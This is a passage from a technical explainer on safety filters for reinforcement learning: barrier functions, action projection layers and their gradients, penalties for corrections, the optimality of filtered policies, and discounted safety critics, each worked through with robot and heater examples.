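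This function requires the engineer to know the stopping distance. High-order barrier functions are a more general method that starts from the distance limit alone. For the robot, the first step is to require $v \le \alpha x$, where the engineer chooses the rate $\alpha$, so that the permitted speed falls as the wall gets closer. The quantity $\alpha x - v$ responds to the acceleration immediately, so the layer can impose a second barrier condition on it. OptLayer's limit on approach speed has the same form as the first step, but OptLayer needs no second condition because the action directly sets how far each joint moves.

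*High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the recipe protects only states that satisfy all the conditions in the chain. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot moving towards the wall at 2 metres per second has to start at least 2 metres away. For some systems the recipe fails altogether. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the input loses its effect in certain states, so no suitable high-order barrier function exists.

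Timing also weakens the protection. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) notes that the ordinary discrete-time condition guarantees safety only at the sampling instants, so a robot could clip a corner between two readings. It adds a margin to the condition to prevent this. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) considers the delay from solving the quadratic program and sending the command. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.2 metres during a total delay of 0.1 seconds.

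Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, kept the safety layer but replaced the prediction of the next reading with a learned estimate of all future constraint costs. Their method needs a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already keeps the expected cost below its limit, and it can use the policy from the previous update. For a policy that outputs a single action, the constraint is

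$$Q_L(s,a) - Q_L(s,\pi_B(s)) \le b(s).$$

Here $Q_L$ is essentially the expected future cost of taking an action and then following the baseline. The allowance $b(s)$ is the part of the cost budget that the baseline leaves unused and that the new policy may use in state $s$. Linearizing $Q_L$ around the baseline's action again gives a closed-form correction.

Because $Q_L$ includes costs many steps ahead, it can assign a high cost to coasting while there is still time to brake. But the constraint limits only the expected total cost, not the cost in each state. Chow and colleagues claim safety throughout training, "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". To reduce violations caused by these errors, they added a safeguard update that lowers the constraint cost.

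### Actuators that are too weak

Suppose a reading is 1.05, the limit is 0.9 and $g = (0.1, 0)$, so that only the first component of the action has any effect. Each component can range from −1 to 1, and the policy proposes $(1, 0)$. The closed form gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1.05 + 0.1 - 0.9}{0.1^2} = 25, \qquad a^* = (1,0) - 25\,(0.1, 0) = (-1.5,\ 0).$$

The actuator stops at −1, which leaves the reading at 0.95, still above the limit. No permitted action meets the limit, so a solver that includes the actuator's range reports that the problem has no solution. In the earlier example with two heaters, a full solver found a working action because the second heater could make up the shortfall.

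Engineers commonly avoid this dead end with a slack variable $z$, the amount by which the action may miss the limit, at a price $\rho$:

$$\min_{b,\,z}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert b-a\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho z^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + g\cdot b \le C + z$$

The solver now always returns an action, but how good that action is depends on the penalty weight $\rho$. With $\rho = 400$ or more, the solver returns the best available action, $(-1, 0)$. With $\rho = 100$, it returns only $(-0.25, 0)$, which leaves the reading at 1.025 although the actuator could have lowered it to 0.95.

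Slack adds a positive term to the denominator, which also keeps $\lambda$ finite when $g$ is close to zero. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, this term grows with the disagreement between several learned critics. The correction therefore gets weaker where the critics disagree most, although the method partly offsets this by giving more weight to the pessimistic critics.

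Slack doesn't bring the reading below the limit, so it is better to keep the system out of states that require it. A barrier function can do this only if it accounts for the actuator's range. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) warns that its construction of barrier functions for higher relative degrees may not be valid when inputs are bounded.

In the robot example, the permitted speed $\alpha x$ falls at a rate of $\alpha v$ as the robot approaches the wall, so a robot moving at the permitted speed has to brake at least that hard. With $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 2 metres per second, it needs to brake at 2 metres per second squared, twice its maximum. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its brakes are just strong enough, but it has to stay at least 4 metres from the wall at that speed, twice its real stopping distance. For a robot moving in a plane with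 a single obstacle, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a design rule ensuring that every state has at least one safe control.

Another option is to learn the barrier from data that already reflect the actuator's range. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated boat on a river with two obstacles. In the middle of the river, the current is twice as fast as the boat's top speed, so the boat can steer around an obstacle but cannot stop in front of it. With the learned barrier, 97.6% of episodes were safe, compared with 88.4% for the best other method. They also added slack to their quadratic program, which stayed close to zero in their experiments.

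### Constraints that interact

The closed form handles only one active constraint, and it can fail even when the proposed action breaks just one. Suppose the first heater in a tank must not increase its power, and the second must not increase by more than the first:

$$a_1 \le 0, \qquad a_2 \le a_1.$$

The policy proposes $(1,1)$. This breaks the first constraint by 1 and satisfies the second exactly, so the multipliers are 1 and 0. The layer applies the larger correction and returns $(0,1)$, which breaks the second constraint by 1. The closest action that satisfies both is $(0,0)$, where both multipliers are positive.

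A full solver finds $(0,0)$ directly, but repeatedly applying the closed form to its own output only approaches it slowly. Correcting $(0,1)$ for the second constraint gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which violates the first again. The next two corrections give $(0, 0.5)$ and $(0.25, 0.25)$. The error halves every two corrections but never reaches zero.

Merging the two constraints, which Dalal and colleagues suggested for signals that interact, doesn't solve this case. The merged constraint is $\max(a_1,\ a_2 - a_1) \le 0$. Its left side has a kink where the two quantities are equal, and a model that is linear in the action can match only one side of it. At $(1,1)$, $a_1$ is the larger quantity, so a linear approximation there again leads to $(0,1)$.

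Constraints are even harder to combine when the action affects them after different delays. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) notes that engineers must then treat each constraint separately, and that finding a set of states that satisfies them all is no longer trivial. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (2025), for example, simulates an inverted pendulum with limits on its angle (relative degree two) and angular velocity (relative degree one). A safety filter kept the pendulum within both limits under normal conditions, but in a test with an unknown disturbance or actuator fault, the filter's own correction caused the pendulum to exceed the velocity limit.

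### Errors in the model

The effect of a wrong sensitivity is easy to derive. Let $g$ be the true sensitivities, $\hat g$ the learned ones and $e = g - \hat g$ the error. Every action $b$ that leaves a working layer satisfies $c + \hat g\cdot b \le C$, so the true next reading is

$$c + g\cdot b = c + \hat g\cdot b + e\cdot b \ \le\ C + e\cdot b.$$

The reading can therefore exceed the limit by at most $e\cdot b$. For the tank whose network had learned half the true sensitivities, the error $e$ was $(0.1, 0.05)$ and the layer's action $b$ was $(0.6, 0.8)$. This gives $e\cdot b = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1$, which is how far the tank's reading rose above the layer's limit.

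If each component of the action lies between −1 and 1, $e\cdot b$ cannot exceed the sum of the absolute errors. A sufficient margin is therefore

$$C_{\text{layer}} = C_{\text{true}} - \sum_i |e_i| - r,$$

where $r$ allows for everything the linear formula omits, such as drift, disturbances and curvature. With $r = 0$ and a true limit of 1, the tank needs a margin of 0.15. The layer then uses a limit of 0.85 and returns $(0.2, 0.6)$, and the tank reaches only 0.9.

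To choose this margin, an engineer needs a bound on the error for every state and action the layer may encounter. Training gives only an average over the logged steps. The average error was zero for the network that learned $(0, 0.3)$ from the operators' logs, although its sensitivities were off by $(0.2, -0.2)$. The formula gives this network a margin of 0.4, which puts the layer's limit at 0.6. The tank is already at 0.8, so the layer would have to cool it and might not be able to do so in one step.

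*Learning to Nudge* (2026) applies the same idea to a barrier function for a robot that pushes through clutter. The margin depends on a bound on the model's error in predicting where the objects will end up, and on how quickly the barrier changes with their positions. If the actual error stays within the bound, safety under the learned model implies safety in reality. The margin shrinks in proportion as the model improves.

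Barrier functions also introduce quantities that can be wrong. The function $x - v^2/2$ assumes that the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared. If worn brakes deliver only 0.8, the stopping distance from 2 metres per second is 2.5 metres, half a metre more than the function allows for.

Tayal and colleagues measured how model error affected a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle at constant speed. They learned the barrier without a model of the dynamics, but the quadratic program still needed one to calculate how each action would change the barrier. They compared the exact dynamics with learned models with different amounts of training.

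| Dynamics model | Mean prediction error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 99.5% |
| Learned, full training | 0.015 | 98.3% |
| Learned, half the training | 0.029 | 97.0% |
| Learned, a quarter of the training | 0.045 | 96.3% |

The paper describes the decline as modest, but the share of unsafe episodes rose from about 0.5% to 3.7%. Its safety proof assumes no learning errors.

Another test added random noise of up to 20% of the control range to the corrected action, and the share of safe episodes fell only from 98.3% to 97.9%. The paper takes this as evidence that the method tolerates errors in the learned dynamics. But random noise partly cancels out over many steps, whereas a wrong sensitivity can push the system in the same direction every time. The comparison of dynamics models is therefore the more informative test.

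A wrong model can also cause needless corrections. The work on receding-horizon critics trained the critic on flat ground, then tested a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground with strong pushes. One version of the layer, which predicted the next state with the simulator's standard model, at one point predicted a sharp drop in safety to about 0.5, while the value in the state the robot reached stayed close to 1. The layer changed the robot's actions unnecessarily, and an error in the opposite direction could have hidden a fall. A version that learned the effect of actions from data coped better with pushes and uneven ground, but worse with frequent noise in the actions.

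A fixed margin has to cover the worst possible error, which makes the layer cautious all the time. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead adjusts the margin during operation. Its safety filter uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts from camera images what happens next. In the test, a simulated car enters a slippery region where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training, so an obstacle that the model places ten steps away is less than seven steps away. The filter compares each prediction with the next observation and becomes more cautious when the error grows. But the error rises only once the car is in the slippery region, so the filter still needs enough margin for the first few steps there.

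## How a policy learns when its actions are corrected

When a safety layer corrects an action during training, the machine carries out a different action from the one the policy proposed. In the earlier example of the tank with two heaters, suppose the sensitivities are $g = (0.2, 0.1)$, the temperature is 0.8 and the layer limit is 0.9. If the policy proposes $(1,1)$, the layer changes it to $(0.2, 0.6)$. The learning algorithm can credit the resulting reward to either action. The choice affects how well the policy learns, but neither option ensures that the policy would be safe without the layer.

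### Two places for the correction

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues compare the two options. One treats the layer as part of the environment. The learner stores the proposal $(1,1)$ together with the reward and the next state, and standard algorithms need no changes. If the policy is a network $\mu_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ that outputs a single action, training moves the weights along

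$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q_{\text{env}}(s,a)\right].$$

The critic $Q_{\text{env}}$ estimates the return from proposing $a$, including the effect of any correction. Its slope gives the direction in which to move the proposal, and $\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta$ converts that direction into changes to the weights.

The other option treats the correction as the last layer of the policy network. The critic then learns the value of $a^*$, the action that the machine carries out, and the gradient has to pass back through the correction:

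$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;M(s)\;\nabla_{a^*} Q_{\text{pol}}(s,a^*)\right].$$

Here $M$ is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix that holds the rate at which each component of $a^*$ changes with each component of $a$. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived it for general constraints. If the layer leaves the proposal alone, $M$ is the identity matrix and has no effect. If one linear constraint is active, differentiating the layer's closed form gives

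$$M = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g\cdot g} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{0.05}\begin{pmatrix}0.04 & 0.02\\ 0.02 & 0.01\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & -0.4\\ -0.4 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $(1,-2)$ returns $(1,-2)$. The layer preserves this change because it runs along the limit, where one more unit of the first heater and two fewer of the second leave the temperature unchanged. Multiplying $M$ by $(0.2, 0.1)$ gives $(0,0)$ because the layer cancels any change perpendicular to the limit. $M$ therefore has rank one instead of two, and the gradient loses its component perpendicular to the limit.

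When more constraints are active, the gradient loses more directions. In the earlier example with the constraints $a_1 \le 0$ and $a_2 \le a_1$, a full solver moves $(1,1)$ to the corner at $(0,0)$. Both constraints are active there, so $M$ is the zero matrix and the policy learns nothing from that state.

Gros and colleagues show that leaving $M$ out generally gives a biased gradient. Suppose extra heat in the tank would increase the reward, so the critic's slope is $(0.2, 0.1)$. The true gradient is zero because the layer cancels the extra heat. Without $M$, training keeps raising both proposals with no effect on the tank. Because the same weights produce the proposals for other states, these updates can make the policy worse there.

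### Action aliasing

The layer maps $(1,1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.4, 0.7)$ to the same action, $(0.2, 0.6)$. All three proposals lie on a line perpendicular to the limit, and the projection maps every unsafe action on that line to one boundary point. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The proposals lead to the same rewards and next states, so the task reward gives no indication of which was closest to being safe.

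Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance between the executed action and $(0, 0.5)$, a safe action that would bring the temperature to 0.85. All three proposals get a reward of −0.05. If the layer is part of the environment, a perfect critic is flat along the line, so its slope does not move the policy toward the limit. If the layer is part of the policy, the critic's slope at $(0.2, 0.6)$ is $(-0.4, -0.2)$, which points directly at $(0, 0.5)$, but multiplying it by $M$ gives $(0,0)$. In both cases, the policy keeps proposing $(1,1)$, although the layer would leave $(0, 0.5)$ unchanged.

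In the environment arrangement, approximation error in the critic may help, as Markgraf and colleagues note. A neural network fitted to samples tends to smooth the sharp bend between the flat region and the safe action set, which can leave a slope toward that set. Such error cannot help in the policy arrangement, because $M$ depends only on the constraints and removes the perpendicular direction whatever the critic has learned.

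Random exploration also gives the learner some information about the safe action set. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution around $(1,1)$, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each heater. The centre is 0.89 from the limit, so only about one proposal in 700 falls inside the safe set.

### When the two arrangements agree

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value function. Every safe action is its own projection, so any policy in one arrangement has a counterpart in the other that executes the same actions with the same probabilities. However, a training algorithm won't necessarily reach the optimal return in both.

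For policies that choose actions at random, the policy arrangement first has to overcome a technical difficulty. The projection piles up probability on the boundary, so the executed action no longer has an ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues solve this by taking the probability of the proposal and the advantage of the executed action:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a^*)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

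The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Many algorithms calculate it with generalized advantage estimation, which combines one-step errors in a learned state value $V$:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\beta)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how far into the future the estimate extends. These formulas contain no actions, only rewards and states, which are the same wherever the programmer places the layer. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that two training runs with the same initial weights make identical updates at every step. Their proof covers algorithms that follow the policy gradient directly, such as Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), but not PPO or Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which modify it.

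For policies that output a single action, the critic takes the action as an input and the two gradients differ. The choice of arrangement therefore matters for algorithms such as DDPG and TD3.

### Penalising the correction

The usual remedy in the environment arrangement is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervenes:

$$r - w\,\lVert a - a^*\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.8 for $(1,1)$, 0.2 for $(0.6, 0.8)$ and 0.05 for $(0.4, 0.7)$. The three proposals now have different values, and the slope leads toward the limit.

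*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists other versions from earlier work, including a constant penalty for every intervention. A constant penalty makes unsafe proposals worse than safe ones, but it treats all unsafe proposals as equally bad, so it doesn't indicate how to make them safer. This may explain a pattern reported by Markgraf and colleagues, that penalties proportional to the correction have often worked better than constant ones, including in tests on real quadrotors.

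A policy that proposes the best safe action never incurs the penalty, so in principle the penalty does not lower the best achievable return. During training, however, the agent tries random variations of its actions. If the best action lies on a flat limit, about half of those variations fall outside it and incur the penalty, and a large $w$ can push the policy further from the limit than is necessary for safety. Because the penalty also counts corrections in later steps, it discourages the policy from entering states where the layer often intervenes.

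In the policy arrangement, adding the penalty to the reward doesn't fix the problem, because the gradient still passes through $M$. An alternative is to add $w\,\lVert a - a^*\rVert^2$ directly to the loss that trains the policy. Like the reward penalty, this changes the objective, but it counts only the correction in the current state. Its gradient also shrinks to zero at the limit, so it can move the proposal to $(0.2, 0.6)$ but not on to $(0, 0.5)$.

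Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, $Q_{\text{pen}}$, which learns the discounted sum of all future penalties from the proposed actions. The policy then follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta\, M\, \nabla_{a^*} Q_{\text{pol}}(s,a^*)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta\, \nabla_a Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)\right].$$

The second term does not pass through $M$, so it keeps the perpendicular direction. OptLayer used a related idea, making one update for the proposed action, which included a penalty, and another for the corrected action.

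In an illustration with a single quadrotor state, the penalty critic led the policy into the interior of the safe action set, whereas the extra loss moved it only to the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this difference to the penalty critic accounting for future steps. The smoothness of the critic's network probably matters too, because proposals corrected to the same action lead to the same future, so a perfect penalty critic would also have no slope perpendicular to the boundary just outside it.

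### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested all these variants on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They calculated the safe action sets from known dynamics with bounded disturbances, so differences in the results reflect how the policies learned rather than errors in the layer. They trained each variant seven times and tried four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2.

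The table shows mean returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights for each remedy. All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Layer in environment | With reward penalty | Layer in policy | With extra loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
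| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the layer in the policy did much worse than placing it in the environment on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs failed to converge. This fits the theory, since the policy arrangement always loses the perpendicular direction, while the environment arrangement loses it fully only with a perfect critic. With a remedy, the policy arrangement matched or outperformed the environment arrangement. The extra loss did best on the navigation task, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. The penalty critic did better on the other tasks, where the best safe action is often inside the boundary.

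These comparisons somewhat favor the remedies, because each figure is the best of four settings. For the energy task, the published results for the extra loss are identical for TD3 and A2C, including the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error.

Without a remedy, A2C gave identical returns in both arrangements, as the proof implies, but aliasing still affected it. Its mean return on the pendulum was −177. The extra loss raised this to between −7 and −8 at every weight, while the reward penalty raised it to −25 at a weight of 0.5 and −156 at a weight of 2.

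Placing the layer in the policy made TD3 training about 3.5 to 12.5 times slower. Most of the extra time goes to differentiating a general solver. For a layer with one active linear constraint, computing $M$ takes only a few multiplications, so the slowdown should largely disappear.

### Does filtering cost final performance?

Engineers often assume that a filter limits how good a policy can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an ideal filter doesn't. Their "perfect" filter has two properties in every state from which permanent safety is possible:

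- It always outputs an action from the safe action set.
- It leaves every action in that set unchanged.

It doesn't have to choose the closest safe action. Any safe replacement will do, including one from a fixed backup policy.

The proof compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered environment, the agent maximises over all proposals $a$, each of which the filter $\phi$ turns into a safe action:

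$$V(s) = \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

In the original environment, an agent that must never fail maximises over safe actions only. The two properties ensure that the filter can output every safe action and no others, so an agent acting through the filter maximises over the same set. The two equations are therefore identical, and with a discount factor below one they have a single solution. This means the best filtered policy achieves the same return as the best policy that never fails.

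The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the largest control-invariant set, that the dynamics, rewards and filter don't change over time, and that rewards are bounded. The policy must also keep using the same filter after training. Standard convergence results apply to the filtered environment if their conditions, such as sufficient exploration, hold there.

The theorem concerns the value of a policy that is already close to optimal in the filtered environment. It doesn't guarantee that TD3 or any other gradient method with neural networks will find such a policy, so it is consistent with the heater policy getting stuck at $(1,1)$.

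Training a policy without the filter and adding it afterwards can reduce return. Suppose the true value of an action in the tank is $-(a_1-1)^2 - 10(a_2-1)^2$, so the best unrestricted action is $(1,1)$. The projection changes this to $(0.2, 0.6)$, which has a value of −2.24. The action $(0,1)$ also meets the limit and has a higher value, −1, but the projection minimizes the distance between actions rather than the loss of value. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the highest Q-value, and applying the same restriction when calculating the value of the next state.

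A real filter can break either of the two properties. If it rejects some safe actions, the machine stays safe but the policy may lose reward. If it accepts some unsafe ones, training can steer the policy toward them. Consider the network that learned sensitivities of $(0, 0.3)$ from the operators' logs. Its layer corrects only the second heater, so its Jacobian is

$$\hat M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

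If extra heat brings reward, the faulty layer changes the critic's slope from $(0.2, 0.1)$ to $(0.2, 0)$. Training then raises the first heater to its maximum, which overheats the tank as in the earlier example. The correct layer would have reduced the slope to zero. A policy trained through a faulty layer can therefore trigger the layer's mistakes more often than random actions would, unless failures also lower the reward or end the episode.

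*FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy through a learned filter without adding a safety term to the reward. The paper acknowledges that its theoretical result is not a guarantee for the deployed controller, because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one.

Experiments by Oh and colleagues show how much the quality of the filter matters. They trained a simulated two-wheeled car with SAC, either to drive to a goal between four pillars or to circle as fast as possible within a square wall. They used two kinds of filter. One used a learned estimate of safety. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a safe stop.

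The simulating filter had no violations on either task in five runs. The learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard CMDP method. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of both alternatives, and the simulating filter clearly outperformed all the others on the circling task. This is probably because the filter prevented many crashes, as in the Spaceship tasks.

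The count of zero covers only the training of the task policy. Learning the fallback policy and safety estimate took 2 million earlier simulator steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks. The filter also checked each action in the simulator itself, so its predictions had no model error. A team with a real car would have to use an imperfect model instead.

### Removing the filter after training

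The optimality result applies to the policy and filter together. In the tank, if extra heat brings reward and $(0.2, 0.6)$ is the best safe action, then proposing $(1,1)$ earns the same task reward as proposing $(0.4, 0.7)$, because the layer corrects both to $(0.2, 0.6)$. Without the layer, $(0.4, 0.7)$ heats the tank to 0.95, which it survives, while $(1,1)$ heats it to 1.1 and destroys it.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested how agents trained with a shield, which blocks risky actions, play a game when the shield is removed. Agents with a shield earned more reward during training than an agent without one. Every 10,000 training steps, each policy also played 1,000 games with the shield off. In these games, the agent trained without a shield was better at avoiding violations. After 270,000 episodes, it outperformed every agent trained with a shield, even those that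 had received a reward of −100 for each blocked action.

The paper suggests that the penalty comes too early for the agent to learn what the danger is. The shield blocks an action that could lead to a violation some steps later, so the agent never experiences the violation. This also means the unshielded agent learned caution by committing violations during training, which a filter is supposed to prevent.

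Markgraf and colleagues counted how often the layer corrected each trained policy. This gives indirect evidence of how the policies would behave without the layer, which they did not test. The table shows TD3 with the layer in the environment, both without a penalty and with the largest penalty.

| Task | Corrections per episode, no penalty | Corrections per episode, $w = 2$ | Return, no penalty | Return, $w = 2$ |
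|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Navigation | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Building energy | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

Without a penalty, the safety layer corrected the quadrotor policy at almost every step, given that episodes appear to last 200 steps. The penalty cut the number of corrections by three quarters and improved the return. On the energy task, it eliminated corrections but lowered the return, and on the navigation task, it increased corrections and lowered the return. With A2C on the navigation task, penalty weights of 1 and 2 led to exactly 100 corrections in every episode, probably one at every step.

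A count of corrections doesn't distinguish between a tiny correction and one that prevents a crash. A policy whose best action lies on the limit may need many harmless corrections. Even a count of zero covers only the states that the policy visited in the tests, and a disturbance could take it to other states where it proposes unsafe actions.

Withdrawing the filter gradually can reduce this dependence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes an agent that suddenly loses its shield as "overly reliant" on it. The paper proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent experiences the consequences of some unsafe actions and learns to avoid them. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real machine it allows the failures the filter was meant to stop.

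Other work keeps the filter permanently. *Safety Filtering While Training* aims for the best performance with the filter still running. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. Safety then depends on the filter for as long as the machine operates, so the filter's errors matter as much after training as during it.

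## Safety Q-functions that predict the probability of failure

A safety layer works best with a signal that changes smoothly as danger approaches, such as a distance. For many failures, nobody can write down such a signal. It is easy to tell that a walking robot has fallen, but hard to specify in advance which postures and movements lead to a fall. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the safety critic in their method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), for such failures. It needs only a label $I(s)$, which is 1 if the state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise.

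### From a failure label to a prediction

The critic's values obey a Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

If the current state is a failure, the value is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the value is the average value at the next state $s'$ and next action $a'$, multiplied by the safety discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. All values lie between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more danger. With a discount of 1, this is essentially Geibel and Wysotzki's equation, and the value is the probability of ever failing.

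As with an ordinary critic, training adjusts the network's weights $\psi$ to reduce the squared difference between the two sides:

$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q_\psi(s,a) - \big(I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\bar Q(s',a')\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $\bar Q$ is a delayed copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting with every update.

A classifier that predicted only whether the next state is a failure would be simpler, but like a one-step safety layer, it would miss failures more than one step away. With the robot 3 metres from a wall, moving at 2 metres per second and acting once a second, the classifier would give coasting a risk of zero. SQRL, with a discount of 0.7, gives every action at 1 metre a value of 0.7, because the robot crashes one step later, and gives coasting at 3 metres a value of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

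A classifier can also predict failure within a longer window. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) trains a predictor of near-term violations in this way. The designer must choose the window in advance, and the classifier does not predict failures beyond it.

Later work keeps the Bellman equation but changes other parts of the method. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the critic trained with this equation to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over. *SEVI* (2026) applies the equation to real robots and adds an estimate of the critic's uncertainty. Its failure labels come from force limits, forbidden regions or human annotations.

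### How the discount limits foresight

Srinivasan and colleagues included the discount to limit how far back a failure signal travels. Their experiments used low discounts, with $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ set to 0.7, or 0.65 in a navigation task, and a default safety threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.1. The table shows the value that an exact critic with a discount of 0.7 gives to an action that is certain to end in failure.

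| Steps until certain failure | Critic value | Threshold of 0.1 | Threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | rejects | rejects |
| 6 | 0.118 | rejects | rejects |
| 7 | 0.082 | accepts | rejects |
| 8 | 0.058 | accepts | rejects |
| 9 | 0.040 | accepts | accepts |
| 10 | 0.028 | accepts | accepts |

Suppose the robot now acts every 0.1 seconds and is 2 metres from the wall, still moving at 2 metres per second. Only full braking can prevent a crash. If the robot keeps coasting, it hits the wall ten steps later, so coasting has a value of $0.7^{10} = 0.028$ and passes even the stricter threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the critic first rejects coasting at 1.2 metres, where full braking still ends in a crash at about 1.3 metres per second. The critic has no approximation error here, so more data or a larger network would not help.

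A discount of 0.8 would be just high enough, since $0.8^{10} = 0.107$. But at 4 metres per second the robot needs 8 metres to stop, which it covers in 20 steps when coasting, so the discount would have to be about 0.9. The right discount therefore depends on how many time steps the machine needs to avoid a failure.

The discount also mixes up how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. A value of 0.1 can mean a 14% chance of failing on the next step and no risk afterwards, or certain failure between six and seven steps away. Because a failure ends the episode, the value equals the average of $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps until failure. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a lower bound on the expected time to failure from a similar safety value. The same reasoning applied to SQRL's critic gives

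$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \frac{\ln Q_{\text{safe}}}{\ln \gamma_{\text{safe}}}.$$

For a value of 0.1, the bound is 6.5 steps with a discount of 0.7 and would be 229 steps with a discount of 0.99.

An agent can even stay below the threshold at every step and still fail in nearly every episode. Suppose each step has a probability $p$ of failure whatever the agent does. The Bellman equation then gives

$$Q_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,p}{1 - \gamma_{\text{safe}}(1-p)}.$$

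If the agent fails with probability $p = 0.04$ at each step and the discount is 0.7, the discounted failure probability is 0.085, which is below a threshold of 0.1. But the agent has a 98% chance of failing within 100 steps, so the threshold does not limit failures to 10% of episodes.

### Why not remove the discount?

A short horizon makes sense for some tasks. *Bresa* (2025), which trains robots for tasks with a lot of physical contact, gives the safety critic its own discount because risk depends on shorter-term effects than task performance does. A robot that presses too hard will exceed its force limit almost at once. When the discount is high, its exact value may matter little. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, discounts of 0.98 and 0.995 led to no significant difference in failures or reward on a pole-balancing task.

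One problem with setting the discount to 1 is that the critic may be unable to tell actions apart. As *EigenSafe* (2025) points out, the probability of having stayed safe can only fall over time. If every step carries some risk, an agent that runs forever will eventually fail, so the correct value of every action is 1.

The other problem is that the equation no longer has a unique solution. For a robot parked safely forever, it becomes $Q = Q$, which any number satisfies. A value of 1 for every state and action also solves the equation. With a discount of 0.7, the parked robot's equation is $Q = 0.7\,Q$, whose only solution is zero.

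In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) tested an undiscounted version on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a fixed walking policy. Their network classified every test state as unsafe. Repeated simulations from the same states showed that about 24% of the states were safe, meaning the robot had at least a 99% chance of not falling within 500 steps.

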